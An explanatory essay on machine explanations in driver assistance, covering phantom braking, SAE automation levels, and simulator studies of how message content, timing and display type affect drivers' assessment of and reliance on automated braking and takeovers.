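# Machine explanations that let people assess a system's responses, in driver assistance and other complex decisions

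## What a person has to check when a machine responds

A machine explanation is any information an automated system gives about why it responded as it did, such as a sentence, a number or a coloured box on a screen. Explanations are useful when a machine acts or advises but a person is answerable for the result, as when a driver supervises a car that steers and brakes by itself, or a doctor reads a program's recommended diagnosis. The person has to assess the response, which means judging whether that particular response is right and so whether to accept it or step in. How much an explanation can help depends on what the person needs to find out and how much time they have.

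On a bright afternoon, a car is steering itself and holding its speed on a motorway. The driver is watching the road ahead, which looks empty, when the car brakes. The driver can let it slow down, with traffic coming up behind, or press the accelerator to override it.

The scene combines complaints from NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), in which the US road-safety regulator closed a four-year investigation into 695,000 Tesla cars. Typically, a car travelling at highway speed lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds with no vehicle ahead in its lane, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator, and the investigators found no collisions. This is commonly called phantom braking, and other companies' cars do it too. A test car from the self-driving company Motional has done it, and Topalidou (2026) reported in *Drivers in France take legal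 action over ‘phantom braking’* that eleven drivers had filed a legal complaint about cars that suddenly stopped without warning.

Pressing the accelerator to override a car's braking is right if nothing is there, but terrible if a pedestrian is stepping out from behind a sign. Let *p* be the chance that the car is braking for something real, *N* the harm of letting it brake needlessly (mostly the risk of being hit from behind), and *H* the harm of overriding braking that was needed. Overriding has the lower expected harm only if *pH* < (1 − *p*)*N*, which means *p* < *N*/(*N* + *H*). If *H* is twenty times *N*, the driver should override only when *p* is below 1 in 21, or about 5%. That ratio is invented, but *H* is surely much larger than *N* in most traffic, so a driver who is only fairly confident that the road is clear should let the car brake. An explanation is useful to this driver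 if it moves their estimate of *p* to the correct side of the threshold in time for them to act on it.

### Who has to watch

Whether the driver faces this decision at all depends on the level of automation. SAE is an engineers' association whose scale runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (the car drives itself wherever a human could). The person's job changes most between Levels 2 and 4, which SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) describes as follows:

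- **Level 2:** the system supports the driver with both steering and speed. The driver must supervise continually and intervene when needed.
- **Level 3:** the system drives under defined conditions. A person must drive after an alert or an evident vehicle malfunction.
- **Level 4:** the system drives under defined conditions, and nobody has to take the wheel to keep the risk down.

SAE called Level 2 "partial driving automation" until September 2026, and partial automation is still the most convenient name for it. The driver has to watch constantly because a Level 2 feature cannot recognise or respond to some events, so the driver has to detect them, according to the previous edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Level 3 the person may look away but must be ready to resume control, which is called a takeover.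 The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after requesting one. At Level 4 the person is a passenger, and the car can bring itself to a safe stop.

People do not always perform these roles. SAE points out that a driver who stops watching the road still has the driver's role but is neglecting it. Researchers do not always separate the roles clearly either. *Explainability in Automated Driving* (Rakotonirainy, Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes people supervising cars at Levels 3 to 5, whereas SAE requires continual supervision only at Levels 1 and 2.

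Most cars are also at Level 2. In China, Level 2 systems have reached 70.5% of passenger vehicles, according to ministry figures in Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*. Level 3 has stalled among the carmakers that pioneered it. Mercedes-Benz and BMW have both suspended Level 3 development over cost and weak demand, newmoney's *Η κούρσα για την αυτόνομη οδήγηση στρέφεται στα συστήματα Επιπέδου 2* reports. Mercedes-Benz's version let drivers stop monitoring the road, but only on certain roads at up to about 40 mph, according to UA.News' *Mercedes to focus on Level 2 and Level 4 systems*, and the company now expects Level 4 in its production cars only after 2030. Because responsibility for the driving moves to the manufacturer only at Level 3, a great many drivers will remain legally responsible for some years for braking that the system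 initiates.

### From the camera to the brake

A self-driving system traditionally works as a chain of stages. Perception software turns camera images, and in some cars radar or laser measurements, into a description of the scene, such as a car 40 metres ahead moving at 25 metres per second. Localisation works out where the vehicle is, and prediction estimates where other road users will be in the next few seconds. The planner uses these results to choose a trajectory, meaning the vehicle's path and speed for those seconds. Control turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. In *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021) sort the research on explanations by roughly these stages, because explaining what the car detected differs from explaining why it chose a path.

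In a case of phantom braking, perception mistakes the shadow of a bridge for an obstacle and adds it to the description. The planner works only from that description, so it picks a trajectory that brakes, and control applies the brakes. Every stage after perception has worked properly. The driver feels only the deceleration, which could also come from a planner that overreacts to a real car or from a fault in the controls, so an explanation has to tell the driver which of these caused it.

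Automatic emergency braking runs beside the chain as a safety backup. It monitors the road for an imminent collision and intervenes briefly if it finds one. In the Teslas that NHTSA examined, this backup is active whether or not the driver has switched on the assistance features, and it gives audible and visible warnings. The phantom braking came from the assistance features. The driver of such a car therefore already has a crude explanation, because a collision alarm shows that the backup is braking. If the car brakes without an alarm, the braking probably comes from the planner. From Level 3 upward, this separation disappears because SAE counts collision avoidance as part of the driving system itself.

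The steps from sensing to action are getting harder to find inside newer cars. According to newmoney, the industry is moving from explicitly programmed rules to end-to-end models, which learn to turn sensor data into driving as a single task. Such a model may contain no list of detected objects for a screen to display. To tell the driver what the car detected, engineers then have to extract that information from the model or train the model to produce it as well.

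### Three questions about one response

An assessor can ask whether the system perceived the scene correctly, whether its response was sensible given what it perceived, and whether it will respond the same way next time.

To check what the car has detected, the driver needs to know which objects it registered and where. Infostart's *Fantomfékezés, avagy amikor túl jó egy autó biztonsági rendszere* (2026) lists typical misreadings, in which software mistakes a shadow on the road, or the edge of a tunnel or overpass, for an obstacle. A marker over the tunnel edge on the car's display would let the driver catch that mistake by looking at the same spot and seeing concrete. The marker can also help when the car is right. In an example from Rakotonirainy and colleagues, a car slows for a pedestrian who is about to cross. If the driver has already seen the pedestrian, an explanation is redundant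 and adds to the mental load. If not, it is critical to safety, because without it the driver cannot sensibly endorse or override the braking. Objects that the system has missed are harder to check, because the display has nothing to mark and the driver has to notice that a marker is missing.

A driver can know what the system detected and still not know whether braking hard was a sensible response. VERN, a Dutch association of professional drivers and business owners cited by Infostart, complains that technically correct emergency braking can clash with an experienced driver's judgement, because the system brakes as hard as it can when the driver would have braked gently. VERN speaks for drivers and may flatter them, but the distinction between detecting correctly and responding sensibly is real. To assess the choice, the driver would need to know things that a box around the car in front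 doesn't show, such as how hard the planned braking is, whether the planner took account of the traffic behind, and what gentler option it had.

No single event can show what the system will do next time. A person needs to know the pattern, including on which roads, in what light and with which software the response occurs. In its notice opening the Tesla investigation, NHTSA recorded complaints of braking "without warning, at random, and often repeatedly in a single drive cycle". Across many complaints, however, sunshine, shadows and higher-speed roads kept recurring, and some of Tesla's own data fitted with its switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone.

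A pattern can also go out of date. Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022 that targeted the problem, and NHTSA counted 45 reports in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Complaint counts are a rough measure because they also rose and fell with recalls and news coverage. Still, a driver who learned in 2021 how the car behaved under bridges may well have been wrong about it a year later.

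A system can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. If it mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, the planner's decision to brake is reasonable but based on a false description. A car that correctly detects a cyclist can still pass too close. A car can also respond correctly for a reason that will not hold later, and the vocabulary of explanation helps describe this last case.

### Reasons that are true and reasons that convince

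A rationale is an explanation that offers reasons for a response, such as "Slowing for the cyclist ahead," whether or not those reasons produced the response. The explanation is faithful if those reasons did produce it, and plausible if people find the explanation convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other, and neither guarantees that the response was right.

A faithful explanation can help a driver recognise a wrong response. For example, a car might brake under a bridge and display "Obstacle ahead, 50 metres". The explanation is faithful if the planner braked because the perception system had registered an obstacle at that distance, even though no obstacle is there. The driver can look 50 metres ahead, see a shadow and press the accelerator.

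An explanation can be plausible but unfaithful even when the response is right. Suppose a car slows outside a school and displays "Slowing for children near the crossing". There are children near the crossing and slowing down is right, so the driver believes the explanation, but the planner was reacting only to the brake lights of a van in front. This does no harm at the time. The next day, when there is no van, the driver is a little slower to brake because they expect the car to slow for children.

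In that example, the harm was to the driver's mental model, the working idea of how a system behaves that a person uses to predict what it will do next. Someone who has learned that the car brakes under bridges on sunny days has a useful mental model, and can keep a foot near the accelerator. Rakotonirainy and colleagues argue that drivers want explanations most when the car contradicts their mental model, and want them less as a behaviour becomes familiar. An unfaithful explanation is therefore worse than it looks, because it can satisfy a driver's curiosity with the wrong answer.

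A response is verifiable if the explanation lets a person check, in the time available, whether the response is correct. The "50 metres" message makes the braking verifiable on a clear day but not in fog. "Braking for safety" doesn't let the driver check the braking in any weather. Some researchers think that explanations improve decisions only when they allow this kind of checking.

People check a machine's responses so that they can rely on it appropriately, accepting its right responses and rejecting its wrong ones. A driver relies on a car appropriately by letting it brake for a hidden pedestrian and overriding it when it brakes for a shadow. Overreliance means accepting wrong responses, including when the car keeps going and should not. In October 2025, a Changan car in assisted mode on an expressway in Jiangxi, China, did not detect a broken-down semi-trailer in its lane. The driver's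 hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds, and the crash killed a family of three. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* reports that the official investigation named over-reliance and distraction as the primary causes. The term "over-reliance" describes the driver's behavior, so it leaves open how much the car contributed by giving no sign of the trailer.

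People can also make the opposite error and reject responses that are right. Drivers who follow VERN's advice to switch off their safety systems for a while in chaotic traffic lose the necessary braking along with the needless braking. The incident behind Infostart's report probably involved both kinds. A car approaching a motorway tunnel automatically braked to a standstill for no apparent reason, and the newly licensed driver behind avoided hitting it only because that driver's own car also braked automatically. Omeiza and colleagues describe the same two errors in terms of trust, with too much leading people to use a system beyond its abilities and too little leading them to leave it unused. But trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior, so a driver can report little trust in a car and still fail to intervene.

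### Seconds in a car, minutes in a clinic

At 110 km/h a car covers about 30 metres a second. The phantom brakings in the Tesla complaints lasted one to three seconds, and in that time a driver would have to notice an explanation, understand it, look at the road and act. Chaczko, Thai-Chyzhykau and colleagues conclude in *Exploration of Explainable AI in Context of Human-Machine Interface* that an explanation in a driver-assistance system has to shorten the time the driver needs to decide whether to act. By that standard, a paragraph of text is a bad explanation even if it is true and complete, because the driver would still be reading it when the time to decide had passed.

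A doctor given a suggested diagnosis, or an office worker given a program's answer, usually has minutes and sometimes days to check it. The doctor can reread the scan, order another test or ask a colleague. The office worker can open the document that the answer cites. Because they have this time, a long explanation with several steps may be worth reading, and it can let them verify a response even if it would be useless to someone driving.

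More time does not always make the check easier, though. The driver has little time but can often see through the windscreen whether something is on the road. The doctor has longer but cannot see the disease that way, and may not learn for weeks whether the diagnosis was right. Drivers can also do some of their checking away from the wheel. They have to judge within two seconds whether the car has misread a shadow, but they can learn before the drive, or work out afterwards, how the car tends to behave under bridges.

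## Telling drivers why the car acts: experiments on content and timing

A car that brakes by itself can play a message that describes the braking, gives the reason for it, or does both. *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) compared these options in an early simulator experiment at Stanford University, and later researchers still use its distinctions. Sixty-four students with driving licences each sat in a cut-down Ford Mustang facing three large screens and drove a 12-kilometre course through city, suburbs and highway. They steered and chose their own speed, but the car braked automatically for hazards such as debris or a jaywalking pedestrian.

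About a second before the braking, three of the four groups of drivers heard a voice message:

- "Car is braking" (what the car is doing, which the researchers call "how" information)
- "Obstacle ahead" (why it is doing it)
- "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" (both)

The fourth group heard nothing.

The simulator recorded collisions, speeding, traffic-light violations, missed stop signs, driving time and how often the car ran over the edge of the road. Only the number of times the car ran over the edge differed significantly. Drivers who heard just "Car is braking" ran over the edge 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for drivers who heard both the action and the reason. Among drivers who were not told what the car was doing, hearing the reason made no difference.

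The drivers' opinions came out differently. Those who heard a reason, alone or in the longer message, gave the car higher marks for being intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable. But the longer message also left drivers feeling the most anxious, annoyed and frustrated, and "Obstacle ahead" on its own left them feeling best. (The averages printed for these feelings fit that account only if higher numbers mean worse feelings, although the paper describes the scale as running the other way.)

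### Why the message drivers liked was not the safest

Koo and colleagues think drivers found the combined message unpleasant because they had to process both the state of the car and the state of the road just when they had to react. "Obstacle ahead" is shorter, and a driver can infer the braking from it. The extra content may also have made the combined message safer, because it made clear which part of the driving the car was handling and so left the driver in charge of the rest. "Car is braking" on its own may have encouraged drivers to leave everything to the car, including the steering, which it was not handling.

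This interpretation is reasonable but remains a guess, because the experiment did not measure mental load or sense of responsibility. The safety result is also weaker than it looks. The reported statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.011, which narrowly misses the threshold of about 0.008 (0.05/6) that a standard correction for testing six outcomes would require. The researchers also report no separate test of the combined message against "Obstacle ahead", so the claim that the best-liked message was less safe rests on a comparison of averages.

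A more basic limitation is that the car braked only when there was something to brake for, and the researchers had told participants that the function would activate only for safety. Drivers never had to override needless braking, so the experiment could not show whether any message helped them assess the car's response. The researchers measured how well people steered alongside the automation and how much they liked it. Still, only the messages that mention an obstacle give drivers something to check.

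Later studies have found a similar gap between what drivers like and what helps them. Wang's *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving* reports a simulator study in which 39 drivers preferred more information, although it may have slowed their responses to road hazards.

Dixon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Authoritative Control Interventions in Automated Driving*, came closer to studying assessment. Their simulated car could overrule its driver in an emergency, either by blocking the driver's input or by taking control away entirely, and then displayed a text message. Messages that gave the reason for the intervention improved the 46 participants' understanding and trust more than messages about who was in control. They also improved appropriate reliance, which is a better sign than trust alone. However, participants' opinion of what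 the car had done depended mainly on which of two driving scenarios they had been in and only slightly on the wording, so they seem to have judged the intervention mostly by what they saw happen on the road.

### "Why" as a cause and "why" as a purpose

The message "Obstacle ahead" explains the car's braking by giving a cause, something that came before the braking and brought it about. A message could also give a purpose, such as "Slowing to let the cyclist pass." People use both kinds of explanation in everyday life, for example when they say that a door opened because someone kicked it or because someone wanted to let her friends in.

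In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025) studied which kinds of explanation people give and prefer for a car's behaviour. They made 14 short animations of traffic seen from above. In one, a blue car slows before a right turn because a building blocks its view, then stops for pedestrians at a crossing. In the first study, 54 people each watched seven animations and explained the blue car's behaviour in several ways, including how the scene had influenced the car (a cause), why it took these actions over others to reach its goal (a purpose), and what changes to the scene would have made it act differently (a counterfactual). In the second study, 382 other people rated the 986 explanations.

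When the researchers asked writers only to describe what the car did, 38% of the answers still contained phrases that imply an intention, such as "waited for pedestrians to cross". Raters also gave better marks to explanations that they thought described the car's goals, desires or intentions, and this perception was the best single predictor of both rated quality and trust. Telling the writers that the car was self-driving made no difference.

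The experiment suggests that people like explanations to mention a purpose, but it doesn't show that engineers should replace causes with purposes. Explanations written for the purpose prompt scored about the same as those written for the cause prompt, and both scored only slightly better than the counterfactuals. Most explanations (73%) mixed at least two kinds. The correlation between how purposeful an explanation seemed and how satisfying raters found it was only about 0.3.

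It also measured plausibility rather than faithfulness, because the writers were onlookers with no access to a planner and could only guess at explanations that fitted the scene. One item on assessment asked raters whether the explanation let them judge when to trust the car and when not to. Their answers are only opinions, because nobody then had to judge whether a manoeuvre was right.

When a driver has to judge the car's action, causes and purposes help with different checks. "Cyclist ahead" lets the driver check whether the car has perceived the scene correctly. "Slowing to let the cyclist pass" also lets the driver check whether slowing is a sensible way to do that, and whether the car speeds up again once the cyclist has gone, as it should. But it is harder to state a purpose faithfully. A planner may slow down merely because it scores trajectories badly when they come close to an object,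 and nothing inside it may correspond to letting anyone pass. If an engineer adds the purpose to make the message more satisfying, the driver's mental model of the car may then become less accurate.

### Before the action or after it

Koo and colleagues played all their messages before the braking, so they could not tell whether the timing mattered. Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look Who's Talking Now*, varied it directly. They put 32 people in a simulated Level 4 car. Each person took four rides of six to eight minutes, with three unexpected events per ride, under these conditions:

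- The car gave no explanation.
- It gave one seven seconds before acting, such as "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down."
- It gave one within a second after acting, such as "Roadway obstruction, changed lanes."
- It explained what it planned to do and then asked for permission, as in "Vehicle with hazard lights ahead, slow down?"

Participants reported the most trust when the car explained an action before taking it. They also preferred this car to the one that gave no explanation and the one that asked permission. When the researchers averaged the results for explanations given before and after the action, trust was no higher than with no explanation. Explaining therefore raised trust only when the explanation came first, probably because it prepared people for a manoeuvre that would otherwise have surprised them. Anxiety and mental workload did not differ significantly between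 the conditions.

Some of the difference may come from the events, because each condition had its own set of three. The car that gave explanations in advance slowed down, took another route and stopped for a police vehicle, while the car that gave them afterwards changed lanes twice and took another route. People may find some of these manoeuvres more reassuring than others.

The permission condition is the most interesting for assessment because it made people judge a planned response before the car carried it out. They did not seem to enjoy this much. They rated the car that asked permission as less intelligent than the car that announced its plan and gave it lower trust ratings, although the two cars did about equally well when people ranked the four rides by trust. Every action in the experiment was reasonable, so someone who approved everything without thinking would have made every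 decision correctly. As in Koo and colleagues' experiment, the design ensured that higher trust was deserved, so the results can't show whether an advance explanation would also make people trust a car that was about to do something wrong.

Seven seconds is also a long warning, since a car at motorway speed covers over 200 metres in that time. A car can announce a new route that early, but not braking for a shadow that its software has just mistaken for an obstacle.

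An explanation that comes too late to affect the response might still improve the driver's mental model. Körber and colleagues tested late explanations in 2018, in an experiment that Du and colleagues cite as one where explanations failed to raise trust. Forty people in a simulator received three takeover requests, some with more obvious causes than others. Half got an explanation after each request, with a delay that Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues put at 14 seconds in *Timing Matters* (2025). The explanations had no overall effect on trust or acceptance, and the group that got them trusted the car less after a takeover caused by roadworks. But this group felt more strongly that they had understood the system and the reasons for the takeovers.

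Bairy and colleagues describe the benefit as better situational awareness, but this overstates it, because people can feel they understand a system without being able to predict it. A proper test would have been to ask participants in which situations the car would next request a takeover. The drop in trust is not necessarily bad. If drivers concluded that the car could not handle roadworks, they may have been right to trust it less there.

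### How much warning a driver needs

An explanation is harder to time around a takeover request, because the driver has to listen to it and resume driving in the same few seconds. *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2021) studied this with 23 drivers who played a puzzle game on a tablet while a simulated car drove itself towards a construction zone. In every condition, a beep signalled the driver to take over 15 seconds before the zone. Some drives also had a spoken notice 15 seconds before the beep, some had an explanation, and some had both. The explanation described a hazard, such as a red car ahead that was changing lanes erratically and whose driver might be ill or drunk.

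Thirteen of the 23 drivers ranked the early notice with an explanation first, and 16 ranked the beep alone last. It is tempting to conclude that drivers want explanations, but the average ranks suggest that they mainly wanted time:

| What the driver got | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| Early notice and explanation | 1.70 |
| Early notice only | 1.87 |
| Explanation only, straight after the beep | 2.83 |
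| Beep only | 3.61 |

Adding an explanation to the early notice made no significant difference. Without the early notice, the explanation arrived during the handover, and some drivers found it distracting. One driver knew from the beep to take over, but the explanation made them forget. Wiehr and colleagues concentrated on preferences, workload and trust rather than on how well people drove after taking over, so their results cannot show whether the explanations made the takeovers safer.

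Bairy and colleagues tried to find the minimum warning time for a very short message. Seventeen people played a computer game in which they steered a figure to coins of the colour named by a single word. They took 2.58 seconds on average to act on the word, which the researchers take as support for their earlier prediction that people need about three seconds. The experiment is small, and collecting coins is not much like driving. The average is also too short for a safety margin, because slower people need more time. Even so, the result suggests that the one-second warning in Koo and colleagues' experiment was very short. Those drivers probably could not have used "Obstacle ahead" to decide about the braking before it began, though they could have used it to make sense of the braking once it started.

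### Spoken or on a screen

Speech lets the driver listen while looking at the road. Text takes the driver's eyes off the road they need to check, but it can stay on the display, and the driver doesn't have to listen to a whole sentence. The evidence on which works better is mixed.

In *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou (2022) showed 340 online participants six videos of a self-driving car doing something unexpected. Some participants got no explanation, and the others got text, with or without a voice. The shortest explanations named what the car had detected ("Running pedestrian detected"), longer ones added what this meant (that the pedestrian intended to cross), and the longest added a forecast (a 90% risk of hitting the pedestrian). Each video paused partway through while participants answered questions about what was around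 the car, what was going on and what might happen next.

These questions had right answers, which makes them a better measure than a trust rating. People scored higher with any explanation than with none, but longer explanations did not lead to significantly higher scores than short ones. Adding a voice helped a little, accounting for about 1% of the variation in scores, compared with about 25% for the explanations. Trust was highest with the middle length. People disliked the longest explanation as text alone but were more satisfied with it when a voice also read it out.

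Some of the improvement is less impressive than it sounds. If a message reads "Running pedestrian detected" and the question is which road user is in front of the car, the message more or less contains the answer. The scores show that people took in the message, which is a necessary step, but not that they could have noticed a mistake by the car. Colley, Gruler and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles*, found less benefit in a similar online experiment with 225 people. Abstract information about a takeover improved participants' subjective ratings but not their measured awareness of the situation, and participants preferred purely visual information to information with sound.

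### When the car should say nothing

As more cars carry passengers rather than drivers who supervise the system, researchers have begun to ask whether every event needs a message. *What and When to Explain?* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues) studied content and timing on real roads, focusing mainly on passengers' trust, sense of control and anxiety. In the most recent experiment, *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, September 2026), 41 people sat in the passenger seat of a fully automated car in virtual reality while watching the road, using a phone on and off, or watching a video on the phone.

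They rode with two versions of a talking assistant. One announced every event immediately. The other followed a script that took account of how important the event was and what the passenger was doing. It announced an emergency vehicle at once, held back news of a later arrival time for 20 seconds until the passenger's phone task paused, and stayed silent about a pedestrian whom a passenger watching the road could already see. Passengers rated both versions on seven-point scales:

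| Average rating | Every event announced | Selective |
|---|---|---|
| Interruption (lower is better) | 3.71 | 2.14 |
| Appropriateness | 4.50 | 5.09 |
| Trust in the decision to speak or not | 4.95 | 4.96 |
| Usefulness | 4.51 | 3.71 |

The drop in interruption is large and believable, but the gain in appropriateness is less certain. Both versions announced the emergency vehicle with the same recording at the same moment, yet interruption ratings for that announcement differed by 0.56 points between versions, about as much as the overall gain in appropriateness. Such ratings evidently shift with whatever else happens on the ride.

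Passengers found delayed messages less interruptive and still as useful. But when the assistant stayed silent about the pedestrian, its usefulness rating fell from 4.71 to 2.39, and passengers did not find the silence significantly more or less appropriate than the announcement. Several passengers explained what they had missed. One said that hearing about an event "confirms that the car noticed the event too", and another said that silence removed evidence that the system had detected it. People who already trusted automated vehicles were much more comfortable with the selective version.

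Those passengers wanted to assess the car, although their task was only to rate its manners. They could see the pedestrian but couldn't tell whether the car had detected the pedestrian too. An announcement would have let them know, even if it sounded redundant.

When an assistant announces only some of the events it detects, its silence tells a passenger less about whether the car has missed something. Let *m* be the chance that the car misses an event, and *s* the share of detected events that it leaves unannounced. If a passenger sees an event and hears nothing, the chance that the car missed it is *m*/(*m* + (1 − *m*)*s*). When the assistant announces everything it detects, *s* is zero, and silence means that the car has certainly missed the event. Hamid and colleagues' selective assistant was silent in three of its six situations, so take *s* to be one half. If the car misses 1% of events,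 silence then means only a 2% chance of a miss, hardly more than the passenger would have assumed anyway. A Level 4 passenger loses little more than some peace of mind, but a driver supervising partial automation has to catch the miss.

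## When the car misses a hazard and gives no warning

A silent failure is an error that the automation does not detect and so gives no warning about. If the perception software in a Level 2 car misses a pedestrian, the planner treats the road as empty, the car keeps its speed, and no alarm sounds. A spoken message like "Obstacle ahead" can't help, because the same perception software would have to trigger it. A display of detected objects can help only if the driver sees the pedestrian and notices that the display has no marker for them.

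A car can also fail without warning when it has detected an object but its planner chooses a path that conflicts with it. The planner in Motional's test car did this when it ignored a cyclist. In such cases, the display shows the hazard, and the driver has to notice that the car is not responding to it.

In most studies of takeovers, the car alerts the driver. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, argue that silent failures, which come with no alert, are probably more common in Level 2 cars and more dangerous. They cite an experiment by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues in which drivers braked later after a silent failure than when they were driving themselves. In another they cite, by Louw and colleagues, drivers busy with another task responded more slowly. Their own simulator study, from April 2026, tested whether displays can help.

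### Six hazards and four displays

Forty-eight drivers, all familiar with driver assistance, rode around a simulated city in a car that drove itself. Each driver met six hazards that the car failed to avoid. Three were in plain view: a pedestrian crossing against a red light, a parked car pulling out, and roadworks. The other three were hidden at first: cross-traffic behind trees and fences, a pedestrian behind an advertising board, and a pedestrian behind a parked vehicle. Half the drivers rode in daylight and half at night.

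The simulator imitated an augmented-reality head-up display, which draws graphics over the driver's view of the road. Twelve drivers had each version:

- no graphics
- perception: labelled boxes around detected objects (blue for pedestrians, red for vehicles and obstacles, yellow for lights and signs)
- path: a green line showing the planned trajectory for the next three to five seconds, with a shaded area for the stopping margin
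- perception and path together

The displays differ in which failures they can reveal. If the hazard is a pedestrian, the driver would see the following:

| Display | Car has not detected the pedestrian | Car has detected the pedestrian but keeps its path |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | No box around the pedestrian | Blue box around the pedestrian |
| Path | Green line runs through the pedestrian | Green line runs through the pedestrian |
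| Both | No box, and the line runs through the pedestrian | Blue box, and the line runs through it |

The perception display alone is dangerous when the car detects a pedestrian but won't stop (right-hand column), because the box around the pedestrian suggests that it will. The path display reveals a conflict in both columns but not its cause. Only the combined display lets the driver tell the two failures apart, though this is of little use to a driver about to hit someone. Wang and colleagues describe both kinds of failure but don't report separate results for them, so we can't tell from the study whether the boxes ever gave false reassurance.

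### What the displays changed

The researchers counted a takeover when the driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake pedal more than 10% of the way down. A takeover was successful if it happened between the moment the hazard, or the object hiding it, first became visible and the collision, a window of about ten seconds. They also measured how long before the collision the driver took over, called the lead time. After each event, drivers rated their trust, feeling of safety and situation awareness, which means noticing what is around them, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next.

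Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 failures in the paper's summary, or about 85%. (Forty-eight drivers with six failures each should give 288, and the paper does not account for the rest.) The display made no significant difference to whether they took over. Hazard visibility and time of day mattered much more. If the results are ordinary logistic estimates, the odds of a takeover were about nine times higher for visible hazards than for hidden ones, and about fifteen times lower at night than by day. Lead time averaged 1.1 seconds, and was about 1.1 seconds longer for visible hazards and 0.6 seconds shorter at night.

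The displays did change the ratings. Drivers who saw boxes rated their situation awareness 0.61 points higher than drivers with no graphics and 0.45 points higher than drivers who saw boxes and path together, on a scale where the average was 5.2 and the highest score was 7. Trust followed a different pattern, with the path display raising it by about 16 points over no graphics and the combined display by about 21, on a scale where answers ran from 0 to 91.

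Boxes probably help awareness more because they point out individual objects that the driver can compare with the road. Wang and colleagues suggest that the combined display did worse because the extra graphics overloaded drivers or got in the way. They also think that showing the car's plan builds confidence. This is plausible because drivers repeatedly see the car follow the green line that marks its planned path.

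But it's not clear that more trust was a good result, because drivers gave these ratings just after the car had failed to deal with a hazard. A display that leaves people trusting such a car more, without measurably improving their takeovers, has not improved their reliance on it. Some trust was deserved, since the car drove correctly between the failures, but one overall rating can't separate deserved trust from undeserved trust.

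### Did better awareness lead to more takeovers?

The researchers argue that the displays helped indirectly, by raising situation awareness. They used a path analysis, which separates the part of an effect that runs through an intermediate factor from the part that doesn't. All three displays were associated with higher situation awareness, which was in turn associated with more successful takeovers. These indirect effects were statistically significant, but the direct effects were not.

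| Display, compared with no graphics | Effect through awareness | Direct effect | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| Path | 0.33 | −0.34 | −0.02 |
| Both | 0.21 | −0.02 | 0.19 |

The sums, which the paper does not give, are the best estimates of each display's overall effect on takeovers. They are in the statistical model's units, so only their relative sizes mean much. For the path display, the two parts cancel out, so its overall effect is about zero. However, the direct effects are very imprecise, with margins of error of more than 0.6 either way, so a real benefit or a real harm is possible. With 12 drivers per display, the study had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, by the researchers' calculation. An earlier experiment by Jung, Labriola and Baek (2023), which Wang and colleagues cite, did find that projecting the planned trajectory on the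 windscreen improved responses to silent failures.

Another problem with the link between awareness and takeovers is that drivers rated their awareness after they had either caught the failure or missed it. Someone who has just driven into a pedestrian will probably not claim to have been fully aware. Some of the correlation may therefore come from the outcome influencing the rating, and the researchers acknowledge that knowing the outcome can affect such answers. Freezing the simulation before the collision and asking drivers what was on the road would have been a better test.

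The paper is also inconsistent about driving at night. Its discussion describes a "night-time vigilance effect" in which drivers were more aware in the dark, but its results show slightly lower awareness at night, along with lower trust and much worse takeovers.

Finally, appropriate reliance requires drivers not to intervene when the car is right. The simulator logged takeovers outside the failure windows as errors, but the paper does not report how many there were. Without that number, readers cannot tell whether a display helps drivers spot failures or only makes them more inclined to take over. The participants were already unusually ready to intervene, because they had practised on a silent failure beforehand and then faced six more in a single drive.

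### Ten seconds with a parked vehicle ahead

The scenario with the parked vehicle shows how little time a display leaves the driver to react. The parked vehicle comes into view at about 70 metres, and if the collision follows ten seconds later, the car is moving at 7 metres per second (25 km/h). Suppose the pedestrian steps out three seconds before the collision, the green line covers the next four seconds, and the driver has both displays. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to brake firmly after deciding to, and the car then slows at 6 metres per second squared. These assumptions are invented but reasonable for a city street.

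| Time left | On the road | On the display | What the driver can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | Parked vehicle, 70 m ahead | Red box around the vehicle; green line ends after 28 m | The car has detected the vehicle. Somebody could be behind it |
| 4 s | Nobody visible yet, 28 m to go | Green line now runs past the vehicle | The car does not plan to slow down in case somebody steps out |
| 3 s | Pedestrian steps out, 21 m ahead | No box; line unchanged | The car may have missed the pedestrian, or the display may be lagging |
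| 2.5 s | Pedestrian in the lane, 17.5 m ahead | Still no box; line unchanged | The car has missed the pedestrian |
| 2.1 s | 15 m to go | No change | This is the last moment to decide to brake |
| 0.6 s | 4 m to go | No change | The brakes must already be on |

A driver who waits for the display to confirm the miss has about 0.4 seconds left to decide, compared with 0.9 seconds for one who ignores the display and brakes on seeing the pedestrian. During phantom braking, it helps to find out what the car has detected before overriding it. But when the car may have missed a pedestrian, braking unnecessarily does little harm compared with the enormous harm of failing to brake, so the driver should brake without waiting to learn whether the car would have.

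The display is most useful earlier, at four seconds, when the green line shows that the car will pass the parked vehicle at full speed. A careful driver can then move a foot to the brake before anyone appears. The boxes can't provide this warning because there is no pedestrian in view to mark, but they can help over a longer period. Someone who noticed earlier in the drive that the display missed pedestrians near parked vehicles has a better mental model of the car and will watch such places more closely.

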